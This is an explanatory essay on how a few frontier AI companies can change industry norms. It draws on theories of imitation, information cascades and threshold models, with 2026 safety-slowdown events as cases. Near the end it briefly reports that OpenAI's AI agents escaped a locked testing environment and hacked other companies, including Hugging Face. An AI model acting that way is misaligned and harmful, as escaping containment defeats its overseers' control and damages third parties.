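# How a few leading AI companies can change the norms of their whole industry

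## What does it mean for a few companies to set an industry's norms?

Companies in the same industry often come to share practices that no law requires, and one or two prominent companies usually get the credit for starting them. The change can look almost instant. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, leaders of three rival AI companies endorsed a call to slow down AI development by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, within nine hours of its publication. In other cases hardly anything changes, even when large employers push for it. After years of their orders to return to the office, Americans still worked about 26% of their paid days from home in July 2026, and *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) dates the levelling-off in remote work to about 2023.

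Part of that contrast comes from measuring different things. The AI case counts people who said they agreed with something, while the office figure counts where people actually worked. If we counted only announcements in both cases, the office mandates would look like a success too. So before asking why rivals copy a leader, it helps to specify what they copied.

### Practices, norms and announcements

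A practice is anything a company does regularly and on purpose, such as testing its products for a particular danger or requiring staff to be in the office on Tuesdays. It becomes a norm once companies in a field expect it of each other, so that a company without it has to explain itself. This expectation matters more than how many companies follow the practice. If nearly every company does something but nobody would care if one stopped, it is only a common habit. A norm can survive even if a few companies persistently refuse to follow it, as long as people keep asking them why.

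A leader is a company whose choices rivals watch because of its capability, size or reputation. A company that moves first is not a leader if nobody notices. A leader also does not have to come up with the idea itself. For example, many AI companies now have a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules for testing their AI models for severe risks and responding to any they find. The concept came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a company first tried it out in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

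A company adopts a practice by announcing it and implements it by carrying it out. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest AI developers to do both, since they must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Adoption with little or no implementation is called symbolic adoption, as when a company only writes and publishes its framework.

Symbolic adoption doesn't require bad faith. A company may announce a norm sincerely, find it expensive, and let managers ignore it. In a less clear-cut case, people follow a rule but it still doesn't achieve its purpose. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *Remote Work from the Office*, surveyed college-educated Americans and found that they spent roughly half of their in-office days entirely on video calls or solo work. Some of this came from people breaking office rules, but the biggest cause was that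 teammates worked in different places. Even perfect attendance could therefore fail to produce the face-to-face conversation an employer wanted.

### Which AI companies count

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time (a model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT). In late 2026, few would dispute that four companies qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Berkowitz calls them the "four biggest AI labs". On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

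It is less clear which other companies belong on the list. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in the same summer as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The Chinese company Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. On December 3 it matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows a similar divide in its September 1 ranking, where the top four models were closed and the next four were open. A reasonable working list is therefore the four companies, with Meta and Moonshot close behind.

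Other people draw the circle wider, depending on what they want it for:

- Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia at the meeting. Nvidia is best known for selling the others their chips.
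- Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*.
- METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, neither of which competes for the top of the rankings.

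Agreement among the four does not mean that the whole industry agrees. Four days after the chiefs' endorsements, the headline of ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described the industry as split over a coordinated slowdown.

### Why a field of four behaves differently

A norm can form with very few adopters when an industry has only four companies, because people at each one read the others' announcements the same morning. If three of the companies adopt a practice, journalists, legislators and the fourth company's own staff will point out that it hasn't. In larger groups this is harder, and most employers never learn what most other employers do about office attendance, for example.

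Having so few companies also gives each one something close to a veto. One employer among thousands can refuse to join with little effect, but one company among four is a quarter of the field. How much a refusal matters depends on the practice. A company that tests its own models for dangerous abilities gets much of the benefit whatever its rivals do. But a company that slows its development can lose ground to a rival that doesn't, and that rival may be outside the small group of leading companies. American AI companies and policymakers feared in the summer of 2026 that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

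According to Amodei, companies in democracies can slow down by about as much as their lead over Chinese projects, and no more. By Raschka's figures, the lead over Kimi was about three months in December 2026. Those figures compare only public models, and companies may well have had better private ones, so three months is only a rough guide to how much they could slow down. Still, a lead that short shows how quickly a holdout could matter.

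### Four reasons companies change together

When several companies adopt the same practice within a few months, they may have followed a leader. They may also have reacted to the same event or pressure, obeyed a law or a powerful customer, or reached the same conclusion separately.

When organisations do the same thing, researchers have often assumed that they are copying each other. *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* (Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, 2021) reviews many studies that made this inference, on schools starting recycling programmes, savings and loan companies entering new markets and analysts picking shares to cover. Its most telling example is the end of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and the auditor of the energy company Enron.

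Enron reported a surprise loss of about $1 billion in October 2001. Its auditor, Andersen, which had disposed of Enron documents, was under criminal indictment by March 2002 and was convicted in June. Most of Andersen's clients left between the indictment and the conviction. A 2006 study by Jensen found that a client was more likely to drop Andersen when other clients had done so, and attributed this to imitation by companies anxious about their status. But Andersen was collapsing and its clients all needed a new auditor, so the correlation would have appeared even without imitation.

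Barnett and colleagues studied which new auditor each client picked, a choice the collapse had left open. Companies imitating their rivals would have chosen the same auditors, while those nervous about sharing an auditor, and perhaps information, with a competitor would have avoided them. The data showed avoidance and no sign of imitation. This finding is about auditors and doesn't show that companies never copy each other, but the method is useful in other cases. A scare may force every company to do something, and researchers can look for copying in the choices the scare didn't dictate. If four AI companies respond to the same alarm with the same unusual remedy, down to the details, copying becomes a much better explanation than the alarm alone.

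If rivals followed a leader, then the leader moved first, the rivals moved after learning of it, and companies that were not watching the leader did not move. Copied wording helps a lot in tracing influence, especially an odd phrase that two people are unlikely to come up with separately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" two and a half hours after Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", so there is little doubt that the phrase came from Amodei. The shared phrase is weaker evidence that the decision came from him too. Stated reasons are similarly weak evidence, because an executive may name a rival out of courtesy or leave one out from pride.

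Which company moved first also depends on the starting date. Anthropic led if we start from September 12. But OpenAI had paused some of its model work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, as Axios (2026) reported at the time. And six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

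**Reacting to a common cause.** When companies react to the same event, they all change soon after it, including the leader, and give the event as their reason. Only the companies affected by the event change, and they do so even if they pay the leader no attention. The September endorsements have an obvious candidate for such a cause, because they came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Barnett and colleagues add that the more alike two organisations are, the more likely the same outside events are to affect both. Frontier AI companies are very alike, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and face the same politicians, so similar behaviour among them is especially weak evidence of copying.

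Signs that a company is obeying a law or a customer include dates that match a legal deadline, wording that tracks a statute or contract, and a practice that stops where the law's reach stops. Senate Bill 53 covers large frontier developers, so a small developer that publishes a framework anyway must have some other reason. Obedience is easy to mistake for copying when the order gets less attention than the result. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to two of its models, and OpenAI later limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government had asked each company to do this, although OpenAI could appear to have copied its rival's caution.

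Voluntary pledges to a government fall somewhere in between. Six companies signed the September accord although no law required them to, but a company may sign such a pledge because it expects a law if it doesn't. Berkowitz suspected a similar motive behind the endorsements, since putting safety first in public may have been the companies' only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

**When companies reach the same conclusion separately**, they tend to act on different dates, differ in wording and design, and give reasons based on their own findings. The evidence is stronger if those reasons appear in documents older than the leader's announcement. OpenAI's August pause seems to fit this pattern, since it followed the company's discovery that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. AI chiefs had also said before September, at the World Economic Forum in Davos,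 that slowing down would be better, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Separate reasoning can explain why rivals held the same view, but it doesn't explain well why they all voiced it on the same Saturday.

More than one of these explanations can be true, because they may account for different parts of a change. A frightening event can make companies willing to act, while a leading company's announcement determines when they act and what terms they use.

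The best of the tests is probably how companies not exposed to the leader behave, but a small field has almost none. No frontier company in 2026 could have missed what Anthropic was doing. Chinese companies are the closest to a comparison group, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of attitude in China. But this could equally be because Chinese companies don't treat Anthropic as a leader or because they escaped the American political pressure that moved the others. A more promising approach is to look at different practices within the same companies, comparing what rivals copied from a leader with what they didn't.

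### Measuring how far a practice spread

We can compare cases as different as office rules and AI safety by how many companies adopted the practice, how fast they adopted it, and how much of it they implemented.

The number of adopters means little without the number who could have adopted. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Sixteen had promised to do so around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, and four more joined them later, so by METR's count at least eight of those twenty had not published one. Averages over a whole field can also mislead, because they can hide changes within a group. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in which nearly 22% of American workers worked from home at least some of the time in 2025, only a point less than in 2024. Among people with a four-year degree, however, Barrero and colleagues found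 that the share of paid days worked from home fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 30.8% in 2026. It is fair to say that remote work barely changed across the country, but that description is a bit too strong for graduates.

Speed is measured from the leader's move to each rival's, and the slowest rival can matter more than the typical one if a single holdout spoils the practice. Comparing speeds only makes sense for similar kinds of action, since an executive can give an endorsement in a few minutes, while the twelve safety policies took more than two years to accumulate. Short-run figures can also be mostly noise. The American work-from-home rate varied between 24.5% and 27.3% in the five months to March 2026, according to FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026), so one low month after a big company's mandate is not evidence of the mandate's effect.

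Implementation is the hardest to measure because the companies hold most of the evidence. Reading the policies closely helps somewhat, since companies can share a label while promising rather different things. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include some measures against misuse of a released model, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven commit to tests designed to bring out everything a model can do. Even a detailed policy doesn't show whether the company followed it. To find that out, someone has to see the test results, find a release that the company held back because of them, or observe the company's work from the inside.

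## Why would a company copy its rival?

A company may copy a rival because the rival seems better informed. It may also do so to keep level with the rival or to soften the competition between them, even if it thinks the idea is a poor one. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into these two groups, information-based and rivalry-based.

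The same events often fit both explanations. In 1985 Nisshin Seiyu, a Japanese maker of edible oils with a small drinks business, launched a honey drink that caught on slowly. Suntory, a much better-known drinks company, launched its own a year later. Other firms then rushed in, with 28 launching honey drinks in 1989 alone, according to *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999). Perhaps they thought Suntory had studied the market and knew honey would sell, or perhaps they didn't want to be the one company without a honey drink in its vending machines. Either way, they were following Suntory, even though Nisshin Seiyu had moved first.

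A company's motive for copying affects how long it keeps a practice. A company that copied to learn from its rival should drop the practice on finding that it doesn't work, even if every rival keeps it, while one that copied to keep up should hold on to it for as long as its rivals do. The motive probably also affects how much the company copies. It has to run a rival's safety test to learn anything from it, but it may only need to announce one to keep up in the eyes of customers or reporters, so rivalry can easily lead to symbolic adoption.

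Managers may also copy rivals to protect their own careers. Asaba and Lieberman note that companies seldom fire managers for a mistake that rivals also made, but blame them heavily for one that rivals avoided. A manager may therefore copy a rival against their own judgement, and sometimes against the company's interest. Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a company is copying for this reason or because it has learned something from its rival.

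### Pressure to conform

Companies also conform because people outside the industry, or their own professional staff, expect it. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three processes that make organisations in a field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organisations a company depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who don't know what works look at what others are doing. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards and carry them from job to job.

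One organisation can face all of these at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes how the two sociologists watched consultants at work in WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had slashed the government funding that the station relied on, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. The consultants recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, which made it look like any other broadcaster. They had brought this model with them, so nobody at WNET had to admire a particular rival to end up copying it.

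Only mimetic pressure involves copying in the strict sense. Normative pressure can make companies alike through their staff, which seems especially relevant to AI because a small pool of researchers moves between a handful of companies. If researchers at four companies all learned to regard a test as basic good practice, all four companies might start running it even if their chief executives weren't watching each other.

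### How an information cascade starts

Copying a better-informed rival is usually harmless for the company that does it, but it can harm the companies that choose later. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion very slightly favours restaurant A. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the tips favour restaurant B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person sees the first enter A, reckons that this cancels out their own tip for B, and follows general opinion to A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have gone to A whatever their tip, so the third is in the same position and also chooses A. All 100 people end up in A, though their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

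In what economists call an information cascade, each newcomer has reason to ignore its own evidence and copy earlier movers. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a simple version. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm has private evidence, such as an internal trial, that is correct with probability 2/3. It can see earlier firms' decisions but not their trial results. It adopts the practice if the practice is more likely good than bad, and tosses a coin if the chances are equal.

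The first firm follows its own trial. The second can infer the result of that trial from the first firm's decision. If the first firm adopted and the second firm's trial is also favourable, the second adopts. If the second firm's trial is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and the second firm tosses the coin.

Now suppose both have adopted, and the third firm's own trial is unfavourable. It knows the first firm had a good result, but the second may have had a good result or just a coin that came up heads. The third firm can compare how likely all this would be with a good practice and with a bad one:

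| | If the practice is good | If the practice is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The first firm adopts | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The second firm then adopts | 2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6 | 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3 |
| Both adopt | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| The third firm's trial is unfavourable | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both adopt and the third trial is unfavourable | 5/9 × 1/3 = 5/27 | 2/9 × 2/3 = 4/27 |

Since good and bad were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the practice is good as 5/27 divided by the sum of 5/27 and 4/27, which is 5/9, or about 56%. The third firm therefore adopts the practice despite its own unfavourable trial. Because it would also have adopted after a favourable one, the fourth firm can't infer the third's result from its decision. The fourth firm then faces the same choice as the third, and this starts the cascade.

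All of these firms are acting reasonably. The third firm improves its odds by copying, but when it copies, none of the later firms can learn what its own trial showed. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality.

The first two firms both adopt a bad practice with probability 2/9, or about 22%. If one adopts it and the other rejects it, their results cancel out and the third firm starts afresh, so a cascade can still go wrong later. Over a long queue, firms settle on adopting a bad practice 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. By the same arithmetic, they settle on rejecting a good practice equally often.

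A firm that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching rivals barely helps. If just five firms pooled their trials and followed the majority result, they would be wrong 21% of the time.

Cascades also start quickly. In this example, the chance that one has begun is 78% after two firms have decided and 95% after four. An industry could therefore appear to reach a consensus within days, based on very little evidence.

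### Why a cascade can end as fast as it began

In the example, the probability that the practice is good rises to 5/7, or 71%, after two firms adopt it. If another 300 firms then adopt it, the probability stays at 71%, because those firms were copying and their decisions add no information.

Suppose an outside researcher now publishes an unfavourable trial, no more accurate than any one firm's own. The probability drops to 5/9. The next firm will still adopt if its own trial is favourable, but if its trial is unfavourable too, it puts the probability at 5/13, about 38%, and refuses. A single study has therefore made firms use their own evidence again, however many had adopted before. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that a study slightly weaker than a single firm's trial would be enough. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani,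 Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can have the same effect.

Companies are much more likely to keep following a practice when they punish those who deviate, or when the practice becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because each new adopter gives the others another reason to stay. A rough test of an industry norm is whether companies keep it after one discouraging report. If they abandon it, they were probably copying each other without much evidence of their own. If they keep it, someone is probably enforcing it.

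Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch offer a possible real example of a cascade among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid corn tasted worse. The change was fast and fragile, but it isn't clean evidence of a cascade. The growers could see the yields for themselves and may have needed a harvest or two to judge the taste, so ordinary trial and error would have produced much the same pattern.

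In this model, a slightly better-informed leader can leave the other firms worse informed. If the first firm's evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second firm copies it instead of tossing a coin, because the leader's result outweighs its own. All the rest then copy too. The whole industry now relies on one company's trial, and the followers are right about 67% of the time, instead of the 71% that a long queue of equals would manage. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their 2021 review that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders.

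This model probably applies to frontier AI companies less than the speed of their agreements would suggest. It assumes that firms see what others do but not why, whereas AI companies publish test results and long explanations, and hire each other's researchers. Where companies can see each other's evidence, they should eventually reach the right answer. Cascades are also most likely for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to announce a safety policy, because a bare announcement doesn't show how worried a company is, while the length of a release delay partly does. A cascade is therefore most likely when companies make a simple public commitment based on evidence they keep secret, such as a security finding.

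### Why one reluctant company can stop a practice from spreading

A company that holds back a product for extra testing loses less business if its rivals hold theirs back too. The cascade model leaves this out, because it assumes a firm gains the same from a good practice whether or not anyone else adopts it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models decisions that depend on what others do, with a riot as its main example. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. This is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks, and people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

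If ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the firm with threshold 0 adopts the practice without waiting for any other firm. The firm with threshold 1 then follows, which gives the firm with threshold 2 the two adopters it needs, and the practice spreads until all ten have it.

If the second firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the first firm still adopts, but each of the others is waiting for at least two adopters, so none of them follows. A small drop in one firm's willingness has reduced the number of adopters from ten to one.

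Granovetter's own version had 100 people in a square, and he pointed out that newspapers would report one outcome as a riot by "a crowd of radicals" and the other as a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens". Business reporters could make the same mistake about our ten firms, describing one industry that embraced safety and another that dismissed it. But a practice can stall without most companies opposing it, and some may be very reluctant even when every company adopts it.

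In a field of five or six firms, a single firm's threshold can strongly affect whether a practice stalls or spreads. Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so that the practice is stuck at one adopter. A government or a big customer then persuades just one of the five holdouts, no matter which, to adopt. With two adopters, any remaining firm with a threshold of 2 adopts as well, and soon all six have the practice. The last four firms did, in a sense, follow a leader, but the leader alone had not been able to move them.

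Adoption is also less likely to stall in a small field. If each firm's threshold were equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to one less than the number of firms, the chance that every firm adopts would be about 36% in a field of six, 24% in a field of ten, and less than 3% in a field of a hundred. Real thresholds aren't random, and a large industry can have a norm without everybody's cooperation. But a field of six has a real advantage when a single holdout can spoil the practice.

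Even two companies can get stuck. If each will adopt a norm only after the other does, both have a threshold of 1 and neither moves, even though they want the same outcome. A company with a threshold of 0, meaning it will adopt without waiting for anyone, has to go first. Counting adopters can also be too crude, because a company may ignore three small rivals but adopt as soon as the largest one does.

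### How pressure reaches a company

A company is more likely to copy a rival's practice when being different puts it at a disadvantage. Potential employees can create that disadvantage by going elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Whenever one of them accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks this works for any company, but more powerfully for the leading one.

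If Amodei is right, this is copying out of rivalry. The other companies need only believe that they would lose staff without the practice, whether or not they think it makes AI safer. *The Role of Peer Effects in Corporate Employee Welfare Policies* (Rind, Akbar and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that losing an employee costs 50% to 200% of a year's salary, and AI researchers are presumably harder to replace than most employees.

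But Amodei has a stake in this story. It flatters Anthropic, which he runs, and he uses it to defend the company's wider strategy of building frontier AI partly to improve how others build it. He doesn't say in this account which practices or rivals he means. A rival that becomes "much more interested" in a practice also may not adopt or implement it. His account is decent evidence that recruits deliver the message, since he asks them to, but much weaker evidence of what rivals then do.

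The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea in general but worries that candidates may say whatever helps them get hired. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they cite the practice, and the other company gets a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

Amodei makes the request after the candidate has accepted, when the job no longer depends on the answer, so the answer is a little more reliable. Still, a person who gave one reason at the interview is unlikely to give another a week later, especially when the new boss has just asked them to pass it on. Ten recruits who repeat a reason their employer encouraged are much weaker evidence than ten who came up with it independently. A rival that treats them as independent could start copying on very little information, much like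 the third firm in the cascade. It would learn more by asking candidates who turned down both companies, or by checking whether more people accept its offers after it adopts the practice.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but he gives no examples. A bank whose contract with one AI company includes outside testing, for instance, could ask its next supplier for the same. A journalist who has written about one company's new safeguard could ask the others whether they have it, and those that don't would find it awkward to say so on the record.

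Insurers and courts work more slowly. An insurer that covers several companies can compare them, and can charge more or refuse cover if one lacks a precaution that the others take. In a negligence case, a court decides whether a company took reasonable care. Common practice in the field is often evidence of what was reasonable, though it isn't conclusive. Once three of four companies run a certain test, the fourth will find it harder to argue that the test was impractical. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If courts take that view, a leader's voluntary practice could raise the legal risk for companies that don't match it. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doesn't think it is enough on its own.

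Whether a rival copies the practice or only the announcement may depend on what each of these groups can see. Journalists and most job candidates, who tend to apply pressure fastest, see what a company publishes. Researchers with friends inside may know if a policy is being ignored. A large customer or an insurer can ask for records before signing, and a court can order a company to hand them over, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

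### Whom do companies copy?

Researchers distinguish three kinds of copying. A company may copy rivals that look successful or have a strong reputation, copy whatever most companies do, or copy practices that have worked well for others. Rind and colleagues credit this division to a 1997 study by Haunschild and Miner. Which rivals a company watches seems to depend on how new the practice is.

Asaba and Lieberman used Japan's soft drink industry to distinguish between the two families of theory. If companies copy for information, they should follow larger rivals, whose decisions seem better informed. If they copy to keep level with others, they should follow rivals that resemble them, which are their closest competition. The researchers therefore looked at whether a company was more likely to launch a product after launches by larger companies, or by companies of the same rank or from the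 same original industry, such as beer or milk.

Each theory was right in some cases. Companies entered the market for a new type of drink after seeing larger competitors do it. Within established types, they often matched companies with similar resources. By analogy, AI companies deciding on an untried safety practice would look to the leader, and once the practice was routine, they would mostly check that they weren't behind their nearest competitor. The analogy is loose, though. Asaba and Lieberman point out that a big company's entry can make a new drink respectable and increase demand for it, so followers might be responding to a better market as well as to better information.

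Rivals can also end up with similar products for reasons other than copying. One study found that the product lines of the ten largest drinks companies overlapped much more in Japan than in the United States, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means identical lines. But Japanese companies had their own vending machines, which brought in about a third of sales and had to be filled with a range of drinks. Smaller American companies could distribute through the bottlers of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and had little reason to offer a full range. Some of the overlap in Japan would probably have existed without any copying.

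Practices that affect staff are more closely related to the recruitment explanation. Rind and colleagues studied 1,487 American companies between 1996 and 2017, using 11,451 yearly observations. They calculated each company's welfare score by subtracting its weaknesses from its strengths in a rating agency's data on matters such as profit-sharing, retirement benefits, and health and safety. They treated companies as peers if their annual reports described their products in similar words. When the peers' average score was one point higher, the company's score was about 0.96 points higher, after allowing for size, profits, industry, year and other differences.

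An effect of nearly one for one is suspiciously large. Companies that sell similar products also hire similar people, so a shortage of engineers would push all of them to treat engineers better. The researchers tried to account for this, partly by using differences in state welfare as an outside source of variation, and the result held up. The ratings may also be a problem. The average score jumped from about zero in 2011 to 0.55 in 2012, which looks more like a change in how the agency rated companies than a sudden change in how companies behaved. Controlling for the year removes a jump that is the same for every company, but not one that is larger in some industries than in others.

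Their comparison of leaders with followers is more convincing. Each year they ranked companies by market share, age and profitability, counting the top third as leaders and the bottom third as followers. They found that followers copied leaders, but found no evidence that leaders copied followers. A labour shortage should affect both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the influence runs one way. They also found that companies that followed their peers became more valuable and innovative, so copying doesn't seem to have been a mistake, at least in this area.

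Companies don't always follow similar companies, however. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which a large financial company sent out teams to learn from other firms' practices, and the teams tended not to pick competitors. In their own study of 527 former Arthur Andersen clients, the odds that a client chose a particular new auditor were 17.5% lower if that auditor already worked for the client's smaller rivals. That estimate is statistically rather shaky, but companies also tended to leave an auditor that took on a larger rival, with the odds of leaving rising by 61%. An AI company might likewise copy a rival's decision to let outside evaluators in but prefer not to share the rival's evaluator, for fear of leaks.

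## When does competition spread a costly practice, and when does it undo it?

Some practices put almost no burden on a company that copies them. Others delay its products or turn customers away, and then a rival may do better by refusing, because it picks up the business the first company gives up. But the rival also has to explain why it lacks something its competitor has, so competition can either spread the practice or undo it.

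### A game with two companies

This illustrative game uses invented numbers. Two companies each decide whether to adopt a safety practice. Adopting costs a company c and brings it v in recruits and trust. Each adopter also makes the industry a little safer, which is worth g to each company. If only one adopts, the adopter loses r in the race, while the holdout gains r but loses h in reputation.

| What happens | Payoff to the company | With r = 2 | With r = 4 |
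|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | v + 2g − c | 1 | 1 |
| It adopts and the rival holds out | v + g − c − r | −2 | −4 |
| It holds out and the rival adopts | g + r − h | 0 | 2 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last two columns use v = 1, g = 1, h = 3 and c = 2.)

A company gets zero when neither adopts, so it adopts alone if v + g > c + r. It follows a rival that has already adopted if v + 2g − c > g + r − h, which simplifies to v + g + h > c + r, the same condition with h added to the left side.

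A leader's example therefore changes what the rival does only when c + r lies between v + g and v + g + h. Below that range, the rival would have adopted anyway, and the leader gets credit it doesn't deserve. Above it, the rival won't adopt whatever the leader does. In Granovetter's terms, the rival's threshold is 1 within the range, 0 below it, and too high to be met above it.

With the numbers in the table, the range runs from 2 to 5. At r = 2, c + r is 4, and there are two stable outcomes, one where neither company adopts and one where both do. If neither has adopted, neither wants to be the only one, since its payoff would drop from 0 to −2. If one adopts, its rival gets 1 by adopting too and 0 by not adopting, so it adopts.

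If these payoffs build up steadily, the first mover loses 2 a year while it is alone and gains 1 a year once the rival has followed. A company that plans over three years comes out ahead only if the rival follows within the first year.

At r = 4, c + r is 6, and the example fails. The rival now gets 2 by holding out and only 1 by following, so it holds out, and the first mover ends up at −4. Both companies would gain from adopting together, but neither will do it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Adopting together is worth as much as before, because r and h both disappear when everyone adopts. A rule that required both companies to adopt would leave each better off by 1.

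The same change can undo a practice that has already spread. Suppose both companies adopted at r = 2 and the race then tightens to r = 4. Each can now raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by dropping the practice, and once one drops it, the other does too. If the race later eases to r = 2, the practice doesn't come back by itself, because each company is again waiting for the other to adopt it. A short period of intense competition could therefore end a practice for a long time. Some AI companies' safety policies already include clauses that let them relax safeguards if a rival does.

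The game leaves out symbolic adoption, in which a company announces the practice but doesn't follow it. This is a serious omission because such a company may avoid most of h while bearing little of c and giving up little of r. If r and h are both large and outsiders see only announcements, symbolic adoption is the obvious choice.

### What raises the stakes

A close race raises r because a delay of a few months can change which company leads. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. According to Axios, they acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible for any company to slow down alone.

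A holdout's gain, r, can also include customers who leave a competitor because its filters are overcautious. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and rivals sometimes use this to sell against the company.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they fall behind. Pairs of players raced for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

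The researchers found no difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had expected more caution at 90%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. A safe choice by the opponent also made players more likely to switch to a safe choice themselves.

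The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often and those who were behind chose it more often, but in the main analysis this effect was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for a player's first move. The researchers also hadn't planned these tests in advance. The study is good evidence that people copy a competitor's risk-taking in a laboratory game, but only suggestive evidence about the fear of falling behind.

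Visibility raises h, since a company's reputation doesn't suffer for lacking a practice that nobody knows about. A recent accident can also raise h. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Altman, until then a leading supporter of rapid development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the pace of development might have to slow.

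An accident probably raises g as well, because companies reassess how dangerous the technology is. This makes it hard to tell whether a company that changes course afterwards does so out of embarrassment or fear. The motive affects how long the change lasts, as embarrassment should fade once reporters stop covering the accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If they all did, one company's accident would raise the stakes for the whole field.

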